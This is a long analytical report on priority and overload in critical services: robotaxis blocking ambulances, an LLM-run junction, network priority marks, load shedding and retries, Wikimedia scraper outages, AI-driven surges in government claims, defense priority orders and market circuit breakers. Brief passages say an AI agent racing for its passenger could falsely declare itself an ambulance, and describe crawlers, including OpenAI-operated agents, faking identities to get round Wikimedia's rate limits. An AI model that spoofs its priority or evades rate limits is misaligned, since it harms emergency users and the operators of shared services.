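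Companies will also have to report quarterly on how quickly their technicians arrive and how they respond to obstructions and emergencies, and the DMV will publish summaries. These reports should eventually show how long cars block responders, information Waymo declined to give at the hearing.

### Blocked ambulances and avoided crashes

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. The car did not treat a line of police vehicles as an order to stop. This weakness differs from those in the December outage, since no remote worker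 was too busy and no traffic signal was dark.

The same article reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This reduction also spared the city's ambulances up to 82 calls for every 100 injury crashes that human drivers would have had.

Crash statistics don't count the harm to patients whose ambulances are blocked. At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency responders on the day of the outage, and there have been other cases, but the total is unknown. One blocked fire engine can endanger a whole building. Even so, if the crash figures are roughly right, driverless cars would have to block responders far more often than the known cases suggest to cancel out their safety benefit. Taking the cars off the road altogether would probably cause more injuries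 than it prevented.

That does not excuse the blocking, because most of the remedies, such as more staff, a reserve of charge and a hotline that somebody answers, cost money but do not make the cars more likely to crash. The exception is making cars stop less often in uncertain situations, which keeps the road clearer but makes them more likely to hit someone. Waymo added its confirmation checks out of caution in such situations, and a company that relaxes such checks to keep traffic moving should measure whether crashes rise.

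California's restriction removed the cars from the roads where they had caused problems but did not stop the city service, which provides more than half a million rides a week. The DMV's new powers to limit a company's fleet size, area or speed let it respond to blocked ambulances in a similarly targeted way.

### A junction run by a language model

If all cars could receive instructions, a junction would not need traffic lights. Researchers have proposed many ways for it to decide who goes first, including letting cars bid for passage. Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah (2026), in *LIDSA*, use a large language model, an AI system trained on text, to settle competing claims:

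1. At 400 metres from the junction, the system begins to take account of a car, which declares its route, its type and how urgent its trip is.
2. The model receives a description of the leading car on each of the four approaches and of the queue behind it. It tells each approach to go, to yield or to share the junction at reduced speed.
3. Ordinary code converts that decision into a recommended speed for each car and updates it every second. These speeds apply from 200 metres.
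4. A separate safety check slows one of two cars if both are about to occupy the same patch of road.

A car at 50 kilometres an hour takes about 14 seconds to get from 400 to 200 metres, and the chosen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, answered in less than 2 seconds on average. The system also stores past decisions and reuses them when the same situation recurs.

An emergency vehicle takes priority over everything else at a junction. Vehicles whose paths cross its own must yield, and the others keep moving. This disrupts traffic less than stopping the whole junction.

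Lakas and colleagues simulated an hour of traffic three times at each of three traffic levels and compared LIDSA with four other systems. The table shows the results for LIDSA and fixed-cycle traffic lights. The priority target is a limit on how long the junction may delay an emergency vehicle or a bus.

| Traffic, as a share of capacity | Mean delay, fixed lights | Mean delay, LIDSA | Priority target met, fixed lights | Priority target met, LIDSA |
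|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 25 s | 11 s | 31% | 57% |
| 63% | 204 s | 22 s | 0% | 51% |
| 94% | 360 s | 262 s | 0% | 8% |

LIDSA's clearest success was in medium traffic, where it cut the mean delay by 89% and met the priority target far more often than any rival. In heavy traffic, it missed the target for more than 90% of priority vehicles, probably because each approach had a single lane. An ambulance behind ten cars gets through only after they do, even if its approach has the right of way. Real ambulances can sometimes overtake on the wrong side of the road, so the simulation may overstate their delays.

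The priority scores are also hard to interpret. They combine ambulances with buses, which do not trigger preemption, so they do not show how ambulances alone fared. In light traffic, LIDSA and two of the methods it was compared with all scored 56.8%, which suggests that some vehicles could not have met the target under any of the three.

The comparison with fixed lights also favors LIDSA because those lights had no emergency preemption. A city choosing between the two would want to know how much LIDSA improves on lights that already turn green for ambulances. LIDSA's emergency rule is a fixed instruction, so a few lines of code could apply it immediately without a language model, leaving the model to settle less urgent claims.

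The simulation covered one isolated junction where every car was connected and followed the recommended speeds. Lakas and colleagues leave chains of junctions and streets shared with unconnected cars to future work. The published rule covers only one emergency approach at a time, so it does not specify which of two ambulances arriving on crossing roads should yield. An ordinary signal controller can give priority to whichever requests it first.

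The tests also did not include a car that falsely declares itself an ambulance. Each vehicle states its own class, so a junction like this would need the same identity checks as a modern traffic light. Any AI agent that had to get its passenger somewhere quickly would have an incentive to make a false claim.

The tests never triggered the fallback, the part of the system that would matter most in an outage. If the language model does not respond within 30 seconds, every nearby approach gets permission to go, and only the safety check keeps the cars apart. That check slows whichever car arrives later, even if it is an ambulance. A safer fallback would run the emergency rule on local hardware with its own battery, so the junction could still clear a path when the model was unreachable.

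## Keeping online and public services reachable under agent traffic

A city runs its own traffic lights, so it can turn them green along an ambulance's whole route. A message on the internet usually crosses networks that belong to several companies, and none of them can promise priority on the others' lines. A hospital or benefits office that works online therefore depends mostly on how each server's operator handles requests once they arrive.

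### Why networks erase priority marks

Routers forward a message in small pieces called packets. Each packet has a six-bit field for its service class, which allows 64 marks. Under Differentiated Services, a router uses the mark to choose a queue for the packet. Mark 46 is for traffic that needs low delay, such as voice calls, and mark 0 is for ordinary traffic.

The sender writes the mark, and nothing in the packet proves that the sender is entitled to it. *An Architecture for Differentiated Services* (Blake, 1998) warned of "theft of service" by senders who give themselves a better class. If enough of them do so, the falsely marked packets use up the capacity and the theft becomes an attack on everyone else. Networks can defend against this by checking marks at their borders. If a network has no agreement to give a neighbour better service, it may reset the marks on that neighbour's packets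 to zero. It may also zero the marks on packets it sends out if it doesn't know how the next network will treat them.

A packet therefore keeps its priority only if every network on its route cooperates, and many do not. *Considerations for Assigning a New Recommended Differentiated Services Code Point (DSCP)*, by Custura, Fairhurst and Secchi, lists seven ways researchers saw marks altered on internet paths between 2017 and 2021. One common alteration sets the first three bits to zero. This changes mark 46, used for voice calls, from 101110 in binary to 000110, or 6. Mark 14, for traffic that routers may drop early, is 001110 and also becomes 6. Routers further along the route then can't use the marks to tell the voice call from the traffic it was supposed to outrank.

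Networks completely erase priority marks more often at the edge of the internet, where users connect, than in its core. *Barriers in Seamless QoS for Mobile Applications* (2018) describes a test in which a phone sent seven differently marked streams over two public 4G networks. Both networks reset every mark to zero, while a home wifi gateway from one of the same providers preserved them all. Two networks are a tiny sample, but the result fits the later measurements.

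*Diffserv-Intercon* (Geib and Black, 2017) proposed a common set of traffic classes for the points where networks meet, but both networks must adopt it. A newer standard, *A Non-Queue-Building Per-Hop Behavior (NQB PHB) for Differentiated Services* (White, Fossati and Geib, May 2026), gives senders less to gain from mislabelling traffic. It defines a mark that puts small, steady streams in a separate short queue with no priority over the ordinary one. A large download that used the mark would overflow the short queue and lose packets, so networks can honour the mark without policing how much each sender transmits. However, the mark gives emergency services no extra capacity.

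### Rejecting the least critical requests first

Inside its own data centres, a company can decide who gets which priority mark and enforce it on every machine. Google's *Handling Overload* describes two controls that work together. The first is a limit for each customer. In an example with 10,000 processors, Gmail may use up to 4,000, Calendar 4,000, Android 3,000, Google+ 2,000 and every other user 500 each. If one customer floods the service, only that customer should get errors. The limits count processor time rather than requests because one query can need far more processing than another.

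The four named limits add up to 13,000, which is more than the service's capacity. Google accepts this because customers rarely all reach their limits at once. Synchronised demand makes this riskier. If agents for all four customers respond to the same event, each customer can stay within its limit while their combined demand overloads the service.

The other control labels each request with one of four levels of criticality, and the server rejects requests from the bottom level first. Suppose it can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 150 at the top level, 450 at the next, 300 at the third and 900 at the bottom. It serves all the requests in the upper three levels and 100 of those at the bottom. Google also expects each service to have enough capacity for all expected traffic in the top two levels.

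When one request triggers others, they inherit its priority level. This matters for agents because a single instruction can set off hundreds of requests. Inheritance stops a background task from gaining priority partway through, but it also marks every minor lookup as critical if the original request was critical.

Netflix uses a similar scheme, in which user-initiated requests can take capacity from less critical traffic (Mendiratta, *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix*). A click is a good sign that a person is waiting, but less so when an agent operates the browser while the user is asleep.

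### Priority in servers that run AI models

Emergency services that use AI models have to compete for the models too. NVIDIA's *Priority Scheduling* documents two priority fields in Dynamo, software that distributes requests among the machines that run a model. The "priority" field normally treats a request as if it had arrived earlier, so an ordinary request that has waited long enough can still go ahead of it. The "strict_priority" field assigns a request to a tier, and higher tiers always go before lower ones.

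Both fields do less than their names suggest. They reorder Dynamo's queue only when requests are waiting in it. They don't reserve capacity, and the strict tiers don't interrupt a request already admitted. A new request may be admitted immediately while others are still waiting.

As with mobile base stations, the lack of preemption matters most on a small system. A cluster running 50 one-minute jobs at once frees a slot about every 1.2 seconds, so putting critical requests at the front of the queue is good enough there.

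Dynamo's queue also treats a negative priority as zero. An agent doing background work therefore cannot place its requests behind ordinary ones, and the operator has to raise the priority of all other requests instead. Clients set the priority fields, so a public server needs to overwrite them when requests arrive, as networks do with packet markings. The fields can be lost even inside a single data centre, and NVIDIA advises operators who see no effect to check that their gateway passes them on.

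AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* recommends separate capacity for urgent work, so that background agents "physically can't interfere" with it. Urgent requests then don't have to wait for another agent's long job to finish, but the reserved machines may sit idle. AWS sells that capacity and so has a financial interest in the advice, but the expense may well be justified for an emergency dispatcher. AWS also suggests cutting low-priority agents off from their tools when load rises. This relieves the system more than rejecting requests one by one, because an agent that cannot call a tool stops sending requests through it.

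### How retries multiply an overload

Software commonly tries again when a request fails. If half of all attempts fail and each failed request gets up to three retries, 100 requests become

100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 = 187.5

or about 188 attempts. This sum treats the failure rate as fixed, but the extra attempts make more attempts fail.

Suppose a server can complete 100 requests a second but receives 120 new ones, and each request is attempted up to four times. Let p be the share of attempts that fail. A request is lost if all four attempts fail, which happens with probability p⁴. Since 20 of every 120 requests are lost, p⁴ = 1/6 and p is about 0.639. The server therefore receives 100/(1 − 0.639), or about 277, attempts a second, but it still completes only 100 requests and loses 20.

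That assumes rejecting an attempt takes no work. The table also shows what happens if each rejection takes a tenth as much work as a completed request.

| Retries | Work to reject an attempt | Attempts per second | Completed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 120 | 100 |
| Up to three | None | 277 | 100 |
| None | One tenth | 120 | 98 |
| Up to three | One tenth | 351 | 72 |

In the last row, the server uses 28% of its capacity to turn requests away. Real servers can do worse. As Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* explains, an overloaded server may answer after the client has stopped waiting, wasting the work, and may then receive the same request again.

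Retries at several layers multiply. If three programs in a chain each make up to four attempts, one request can become 64 (4 × 4 × 4). Agents can easily create such a chain, because the code library may retry a request, the agent's software may repeat the failed step, and the model may then try the whole task again. Google allows retries only at the layer directly above the overloaded one. It also limits each request to three attempts and stops a client from retrying once retries make up 10% of its requests. In a severe overload, the three-attempt limit alone still allows almost three times the original traffic, while the 10% rule cuts that to 1.1 times.

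Google's client programs also hold back requests before sending them. Each client counts how many requests its applications attempted in the past two minutes and how many the server accepted. It then drops new requests with probability

(attempted − 2 × accepted) / (attempted + 1)

or not at all if the result is negative. If the applications attempted 1,000 and the server accepted 200, the client drops about 60%. The other 400 reach the server, which accepts 200 and rejects 200. This works because Google controls the clients. A public website that receives strangers' agents cannot count on it.

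### Spacing out retries

An agent that retries every 10 seconds makes 360 retries in an hour. With exponential backoff, it doubles the wait after each retry, from 10 seconds to 20, then 40, and so on, and makes only eight.

Clients that fail at the same moment can still retry at the same moment if they only double their waits. Each client therefore also needs to make its wait partly random, as barred phones and British car chargers do.

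Like access barring, backoff favours clients that ignore it. It can also hurt critical users. After eight failed retries, the next wait in the doubling sequence is almost 43 minutes, and a hospital's system could still be waiting for most of that time after the server has recovered. Critical clients need a much lower maximum wait. A server can handle their more frequent retries if there are few such clients and it rejects other requests first.

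### What automated traffic does to Wikimedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has measured how much of its traffic comes from bots. In April 2025, bots accounted for about 35% of its page views but at least 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic, according to figures in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper by Wikipedia's editors. Popular pages take few resources to serve because copies are kept close to readers. A bot that reads everything also requests obscure pages, which have to come from the core data centres. If both shares describe the same traffic, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely to be resource-intensive as a person's. A limit on the number of requests would not account for that difference.

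In May 2026 such traffic disrupted the Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone search the database of facts behind Wikipedia. Wikimedia's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), the engineers' own record, traces how the trouble spread:

1. On 7 May, scrapers (programs that copy data in bulk) sent so many queries that the service began to time out for many users.
2. The overloaded service started rejecting requests, including those from the internal program that supplies it with new edits.
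3. Its data fell behind, and another safeguard responded to the delay by throttling requests to wikidata.org itself.

The update program was a critical user, but nobody had listed it as one. On Friday 8 May, an engineer had a simple patch to exempt the program but did not want to deploy it just before a weekend without thinking through the side effects. This caution was reasonable, and it shows why operators should settle exemptions before an emergency.

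The engineers limited the scrapers they found in a sample of one in 128 web requests, but the sample had missed one, and the outage continued through the weekend. A scraper that sends 1,000 slow queries an hour would appear only about eight times an hour in such a sample. On Monday they found the missing scraper in the service's full logs and blocked it, and time-outs returned to normal. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

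In October, Wikimedia said that agents operated by OpenAI had crawled millions of its pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the service, and that this traffic may have contributed to the outage. The engineers had seen several scrapers at once, and it is uncertain how much of the load came from OpenAI's agents.

Per-user limits are hard to enforce when users disguise who they are. Wikimedia told an internet research group in July 2025 that some crawlers fake their identities and get around rate limits. The Engelberg Center at New York University used a survey and 17 interviews to study bots that strain online collections. Some institutions were reluctant to discuss the problem openly because they worried that details of their defences would tip off the bots' operators.

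Wikimedia has also agreed to sell access to Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others, and the revenue can help cover the cost of heavy use. *Mining the commons* raises the objection that such deals come close to fencing off a shared resource for private gain.

### Floods of requests to governments

Courts cannot hire judges within hours, the way websites can add servers. Schmitz and colleagues found the 84 cases of surging demand mentioned earlier by searching across 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as tax, housing and courts. They used a language model with web search to identify 2,288 candidate services, then filled in the details through further rounds of automated research. A person checked each case before it entered the dataset.

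Each case had to meet three criteria: a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source who attributed the change to AI. Fewer than 4% of the candidates met all three. Of the 84 that did, 19 concerned courts and legal services, more than any other area.

Officials blamed AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. The weak point of the evidence is that it relies on their opinions about the cause, when new laws and economic trouble also change demand. Only 25 cases have yearly figures, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The count could also be too low, because officials may recognise a machine-written letter but can't tell whether a person or AI filled in a short online form. The cases make it likely that AI is adding to demand in many places, but they don't show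 by how much.

Schmitz and colleagues consider a service most exposed when a successful request is worth money and the effort of applying used to deter people, as with court claims and tax returns. A legal duty to process every request makes a surge harder to handle, while a natural limit, such as one tax return a year, keeps the number of requests down. The effects have been moderate so far, with overworked staff and some agencies asking for more money, and Schmitz and colleagues think outright collapse is unlikely.

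### Longer requests

Receiving more requests is a separate problem from receiving longer or more complex ones. Of the 84 cases, 8 involved only more requests, 34 involved only longer or more complex requests, and 42 involved both. Some letters to German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long.

Suppose an office has 2,000 staff hours a month, enough to process 1,000 claims at two hours each. AI then raises the number of claims by 20% and the time each one takes by 50%, so the work grows to 1,200 × 3 = 3,600 hours. If the office turns away 200 claims to stay at the old 1,000, the rest still take 3,000 hours, 50% more than it has.

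Length limits or structured forms address the extra complexity directly. A form with fixed boxes is quicker to process, and software can check parts of it. But the form may have no room for an unusual fact that decides someone's case, so people need a way to add such facts.

### Who loses when governments add friction

Governments responded to the surge in just over half of the cases. The table shows how often they used three kinds of response.

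| Response | Cases | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools for staff | 21 | Detecting fake medical certificates | Laws may restrict automated decisions |
| Friction | 14 | Blocking submissions from certain internet addresses | Also deters people with valid claims |
| Redesign | 13 | Checking that case numbers are genuine | Larger changes can take years |

Governments could also make benefits smaller or harder to qualify for, which usually requires legislation. Adding friction is the quickest response and has worked in earlier surges, so Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to fall back on it.

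But many of the extra requests may be legitimate. Complicated forms have always kept some people from claiming what the law entitles them to, and Britain's benefits department bases its budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If AI tools help these people apply, part of the surge reflects needs that the government had been able to ignore. Most of the cases involved ordinary people acting honestly, though some involved bad faith, including false medical certificates in Brazil and mass challenges to voter registrations in the United States.

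The German social courts are harder to judge. People there now contest refusals more often because it is easy, and Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that their chances of winning have improved. The additional cases could still be worthwhile, because 55% more cases at the same success rate would mean 55% more people winning.

A fee screens claims by their expected value to the claimant, which is a poor guide to whether they are valid. Suppose filing costs €20. A pensioner who is certain to win €15 will not file, but a company whose weak claims each have a 10% chance of winning €500 will, because it expects €50 from each. Refunding the fee to winners makes filing worthwhile for the pensioner, provided she can spare €20 while she waits. The company would still file, because it would pay an average of only €18 per claim.

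A limit on claims per person would restrict the company if it files in its own name, without charging the pensioner anything. This limit requires a reliable way to identify claimants, which Schmitz and colleagues recommend building into the most exposed services before a surge arrives. They also advise governments to check now which services are vulnerable and which responses are legal. Early preparation matters because a redesign that takes years won't help once the backlog has formed.

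Neither fees nor limits put the most urgent claim first. Delays in most of these services don't endanger life. A late decision on a property tax objection does no one serious harm, but a late decision on disability pay can leave someone without food or medicine. Offices could give such urgent claims their own queue and decide which ones qualify using facts they can check, such as the date of an eviction or of the last payment. They should not judge urgency by a letter's tone, since a language model can make any letter sound desperate.

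## Priority orders and trading halts in markets

A benefits office can reorder only its own queue of claims, but the US government can also require private companies to fill military orders before earlier orders from other customers. Financial markets rely more on trading halts, which stop all traders at once. A halt gives people time to check prices and fix faulty software, but unlike a priority order, it doesn't determine who gets scarce goods.

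### How a rated order works

The US Commerce Department runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which puts government orders ahead of commercial ones. It has two ratings, DO and DX. All DO orders rank equally and go before unrated orders, and DX orders go before both, according to *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules. The Defense Department gives most of its contracts a DO rating and keeps DX for a short list of programmes.

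The Code of Federal Regulations (2003) requires a company to accept every rated order it receives, with some exceptions. If the company cannot deliver by the requested date, for example, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet.

A rated order needs a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is certified for national defence. If any of these is missing, the order is unrated, according to a flowchart from BIS (2025), the Commerce Department bureau in charge. A company that delays other customers' orders to fill a rated order is legally protected against their claims only if the rated order was valid, so it has a reason to check the paperwork.

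Suppose a factory can make 10 pumps this week and has promised 6 to a dairy and 4 to a town's waterworks. The Navy then places a DO order for 5. The factory must accept it, which leaves 5 pumps for the dairy and the waterworks. A DX order for 8 then arrives, so the Navy gets 2 pumps this week and the rest later, and the dairy and the waterworks get none. The waterworks is a critical service, but it ranks with the dairy because nobody has rated its order.

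To get motors for the rated pumps, the factory must put the customer's rating on its own order to the motor maker, which must do the same with its suppliers. Otherwise, the factory could put the Navy first and still wait for motors behind a washing machine company. Google's servers pass on priority in a similar way when one request triggers others.

### Who waited during the pandemic

In late 2020 the government used rated orders to speed up Covid-19 vaccine production. Catalent, which fills vials for other drug companies, had to put vaccine work ahead of Tepezza, a treatment for an eye disease that can damage sight. Tepezza's maker, Horizon Therapeutics, ran short of the drug, and patients had to postpone or interrupt treatment until the following spring.

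Rated orders also tied up filters and other supplies that vaccine makers abroad needed. In April 2021, India's Serum Institute publicly asked the United States to allow more exports of these materials. In June, the US government removed the ratings from supplies for three vaccines that it had not authorised for domestic use, so that suppliers could decide which customers to serve first.

Putting vaccines first may well have saved far more people than it harmed. But the delay to Tepezza was a side effect that the rating system could not take into account, because an unrated order includes no information about how badly the buyer needs the product. Suppliers' legal protection also makes it hard for a buyer whose order is delayed to recover its losses.

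### When too many orders had top priority

Priority ratings failed on a large scale early in the Second World War. The United States began in 1940 with grades A, B and C, each with ten subdivisions. Military buyers gave out so many A ratings that A-rated orders competed with each other. Officials added finer grades such as A-1-a, and later AA and AAA above them.

New grades helped only briefly because nothing limited how much each buyer could order at the top grade. In the first six months of 1942, the military and other agencies placed contracts worth more than $100 billion, more than the country had ever produced in a year. Contractors could extend their rating to orders for any material they judged necessary. A separate committee divided up the available metal every quarter, but the officials issuing ratings did not keep within its totals, and ratings never expired. A rating became known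 as a "hunting license" because it let the holder look for steel without any assurance of finding it.

The competition also produced waste. Shipyards took steel that the Navy needed, and landing craft production took steel from both. Some locomotive factories switched to making tanks when locomotives were scarcer than tanks.

A simple example shows why a shortage of several materials is so damaging under this system. Suppose 100 factories each need one unit of steel, one of copper and one of aluminium to finish a product, and there are only 60 units of each. All the factories hold the top rating, so each has a 60% chance of getting any one metal. If those chances are independent, the share of factories that get all three is

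0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

so only about 22 factories finish their products. The other 38 units of each metal sit in factories that cannot use them. If an official instead gave 60 factories a full set, all 60 could finish. Real factories could trade or wait for the next delivery, so the actual waste would have been smaller.

### Fixed quantities instead of ranks

In mid-1942, the U.S. government made about 30,000 metalworking plants report their needs, then set amounts for each plant. Critics objected that the system was too much to run from one place, and that companies making parts seldom knew which finished products their parts would go into.

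The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), published that November, worked from the top down. It covered steel, copper and aluminium, and had three main steps:

1. Each agency worked out how much metal its programme needed, using lists of the materials in each product.
2. The board cut the requests until they fitted the expected supply, and gave each agency a fixed quantity for the quarter.
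3. The agency divided its quantity among its contractors, who passed on shares to their suppliers.

Fourteen agencies, including one that represented civilians, received these allotments, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). The plan took partial effect in April 1943 and full effect in July.

An agency that wanted more tanks now had to give up something else from its allotment, whereas a top rating had required no such trade-off. The plan addressed the second of the four conditions for a guarantee, that critical demand must fit within capacity, by making officials add up the demand before they issued any claims on capacity.

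The plan was fully in force for only half of 1943, and by then most of the new war factories were already complete. It may therefore deserve less credit for that year's huge output of weapons than historians have often given it.

The present system still ranks orders and sets no fixed limit on the number of DO ratings. It can work as long as rated orders take up a modest share of what suppliers can make. In a large war, the DO rating could lose its value, as the old A grades did.

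### Stopping the whole market

On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than 20%. In response, exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers, which stop trading in all shares when an index falls too far below the previous day's close. The present US version uses the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. China introduced a much tighter circuit breaker in January 2016.

| Length of halt | United States, since 2013 | China, January 2016 |
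|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Fall of 7%, and again at 13% | Move of 5% in either direction |
| Rest of the day | Fall of 20% | Move of 7% in either direction |

US trading has stopped this way four times under the present rules, all in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and the brokers' regulator wrote with advice from large trading and investment firms.

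| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

All 9,000-plus listed shares and funds stopped trading on time, though options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that came in after the halts. Futures, which are contracts on the index's later value, trade on a separate exchange. That exchange took about a minute longer to stop trading because its staff had to hear of each halt on a conference call and then stop trading by hand. About 4,400 contracts were traded during the delay. A minute is a long time for trading software, and an automatic link would make halting futures more dependable.

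The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices swung less after trading resumed, but nobody knows how much they would have swung without a halt.

### Price bands for single shares

A market-wide circuit breaker does not halt trading when a single share collapses. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier, and some shares sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled those trades. US regulators then introduced price bands, which prevent such trades.

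*“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) explains how the price bands work. If a large company's share has traded at an average of $100 over the past five minutes, then for most of the day nobody can trade it more than 5% away from that price, which means below $95 or above $105. If the lowest asking price falls to $95 and every bid is lower, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues normally if, within that time, buyers accept the offers at $95 or sellers withdraw them. Otherwise, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and reopens it with an auction.

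The band moves with the average, so it limits how fast a price can fall, not how far. If a share drops by a steady 1% a minute, the five-minute average is only about 2.5% above the current price, and the price stays inside the band even if the average is updated slightly late. After half an hour the share has lost 26% of its value without a pause in trading. Only the market-wide breakers can stop a slow collapse, and they act only if the whole index falls.

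Most trading pauses in early 2020 did not reflect a lasting change in a company's value. Moise (2023), in *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, found that the price moved back afterwards in 76% of cases among large shares and heavily traded funds, and in 79% among the rest. A temporary lack of buyers or sellers usually triggered the pause. A pause then protects someone from selling far too cheaply, but 15 seconds was evidently too short for buyers to return. Moise also estimates that pauses made trading more expensive.

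### Stopping faulty orders at the broker

Price bands react after bad orders have reached the market. The Market Access Rule, one of the newer protections listed in NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity*, requires brokers to check orders before they get there. A broker's systems must block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit, appear to be duplicates, or have a price or size that suggests a mistake.

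In August 2012, old code at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders. The company lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes and later paid a $12 million fine because its controls had not met the SEC's market access rule. Many of the orders looked normal individually, but a check on the total sent in the past minute could have caught them. A price band reacts only if orders move a share's price far enough.

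### 24 August 2015

Price bands themselves caused problems on a morning when fear about China's economy sent US shares down sharply. Trading paused 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Of these pauses, 1,058 affected just 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

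Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, nearly half of the relevant shares on the New York Stock Exchange did not open on time because of the exchange's own safeguards. Without their prices, traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and 19% of exchange-traded funds fell by 20% or more. Most prices had recovered by midday.

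Investors with automatic instructions were hurt most. One financial adviser had set orders to sell if a fund fell by 15%, but the orders went through at losses of around 30%. Such an order is a very simple agent, and it sold at the worst moment because its rule included no check on whether the price was reasonable.

Late openings cannot be the whole explanation, since a fund that tracks Nasdaq-listed shares also swung wildly even though those shares all opened on time. Regulators found one clear fault in the bands, which sometimes started the day from an unrealistic price when a share did not trade in its opening auction. After they changed that starting price, pauses fell by more than 75%, according to Hughes in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*.

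### Do traders rush before a halt?

China's circuit breaker lasted four trading days. On 4 January 2016, the first day, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m., which halted trading for 15 minutes. By 1:33 the fall had reached 7%, which closed the market for the day. On 7 January the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened. Trading restarted at 9:57, and the market had closed for the day by 9:58. Regulators suspended the rule from the next morning.

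Many people blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who fear being locked in sell early and so trigger the halt they want to avoid. Jian, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, using second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the index approached a trigger, sudden price jumps became more likely and traders demanded more immediate sales, but offers to buy did not increase. Ordinary volatility stayed about the same. Jumps did not become more likely when the market fell as far in a comparison period without a circuit breaker. This comparison is the best evidence for a magnet effect in China, because without it the falling market alone could explain the rush to sell.

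The evidence is still thin. *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) uses more than 30 million observations of individual trades, but all of them concern the same four halts on two days. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% triggers.

US studies also disagree. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a halt as a risk to investors, who cannot sell during it if bad news arrives. Some therefore sell as a halt approaches, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. Futures prices from 2013 to 2020 were consistent with this, as volatility rose at an increasing rate when the index neared a trigger. However, the index nears a trigger only after a large fall, when investors are nervous anyway.

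The exchanges' trade association, WFE, found instead that US traders held back just before the halts of March 2020. The MWCB Working Group also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, partly because prices kept falling after the halts instead of settling at the trigger. Those continued falls are weak evidence, since a magnet effect is a rush before a halt and has little bearing on where prices go afterwards. Both groups represent exchanges, which run the circuit breakers.

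I think the design explains much of the difference between the two countries. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would lock investors in until the next day in China, compared with 13 points in the US. Chen also argues, in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that triggers should be wider where prices normally move more. If daily moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5%, a 5% trigger stops trading about once a month. With a standard deviation of 1%, the same trigger would almost never stop trading, although real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts.

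### Ranking by fee

Cryptocurrency markets had no circuit breaker and stayed open on 12 March 2020, the day of the second US trading halt. Many of them used a network that gave priority to users who paid more.

That network was Ethereum, a public ledger that anyone can write to. Each batch of new entries had limited room, and the computers that assembled the batches, called miners, generally took the entries that offered the highest fees. Fees are measured in gwei, or billionths of an ether, the network's currency. The average fee for each step of computation was 78 gwei on 12 March and 85 gwei on 13 March, compared with about 12 gwei in the following days, according to ConsenSys' *How the Ethereum Blockchain Network Performed During the Global Market Shocks*.

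MakerDAO, a lending system on Ethereum, depended on ether price updates and auction bids getting through. It needed the price because people pledged ether as security to borrow Dai, a currency worth about a dollar. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* explains that if a borrower's ether became worth too little to cover the loan, MakerDAO auctioned it in lots of 50 ether, and automated bidders called keepers competed to buy it with Dai.

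As the price of ether collapsed, MakerDAO registered the fall late and then started many auctions at once. High fees kept some keepers' bids from getting through, so others won lots for almost nothing. ForkLog reported 1,462 such auctions, with losses of $8.3 million. The average loss was about $5,700, roughly the value of 50 ether that day.

MakerDAO ended up with about $4 million of bad debt, and some borrowers lost all the ether they had pledged. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reports that these borrowers received no compensation.

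The fees themselves were small compared with the prize. At least one keeper was bidding close to zero while offering 300 gwei. If a bid takes 200,000 steps, an assumed but plausible figure, its fee at that rate is

200,000 × 300 = 60 million gwei = 0.06 ether

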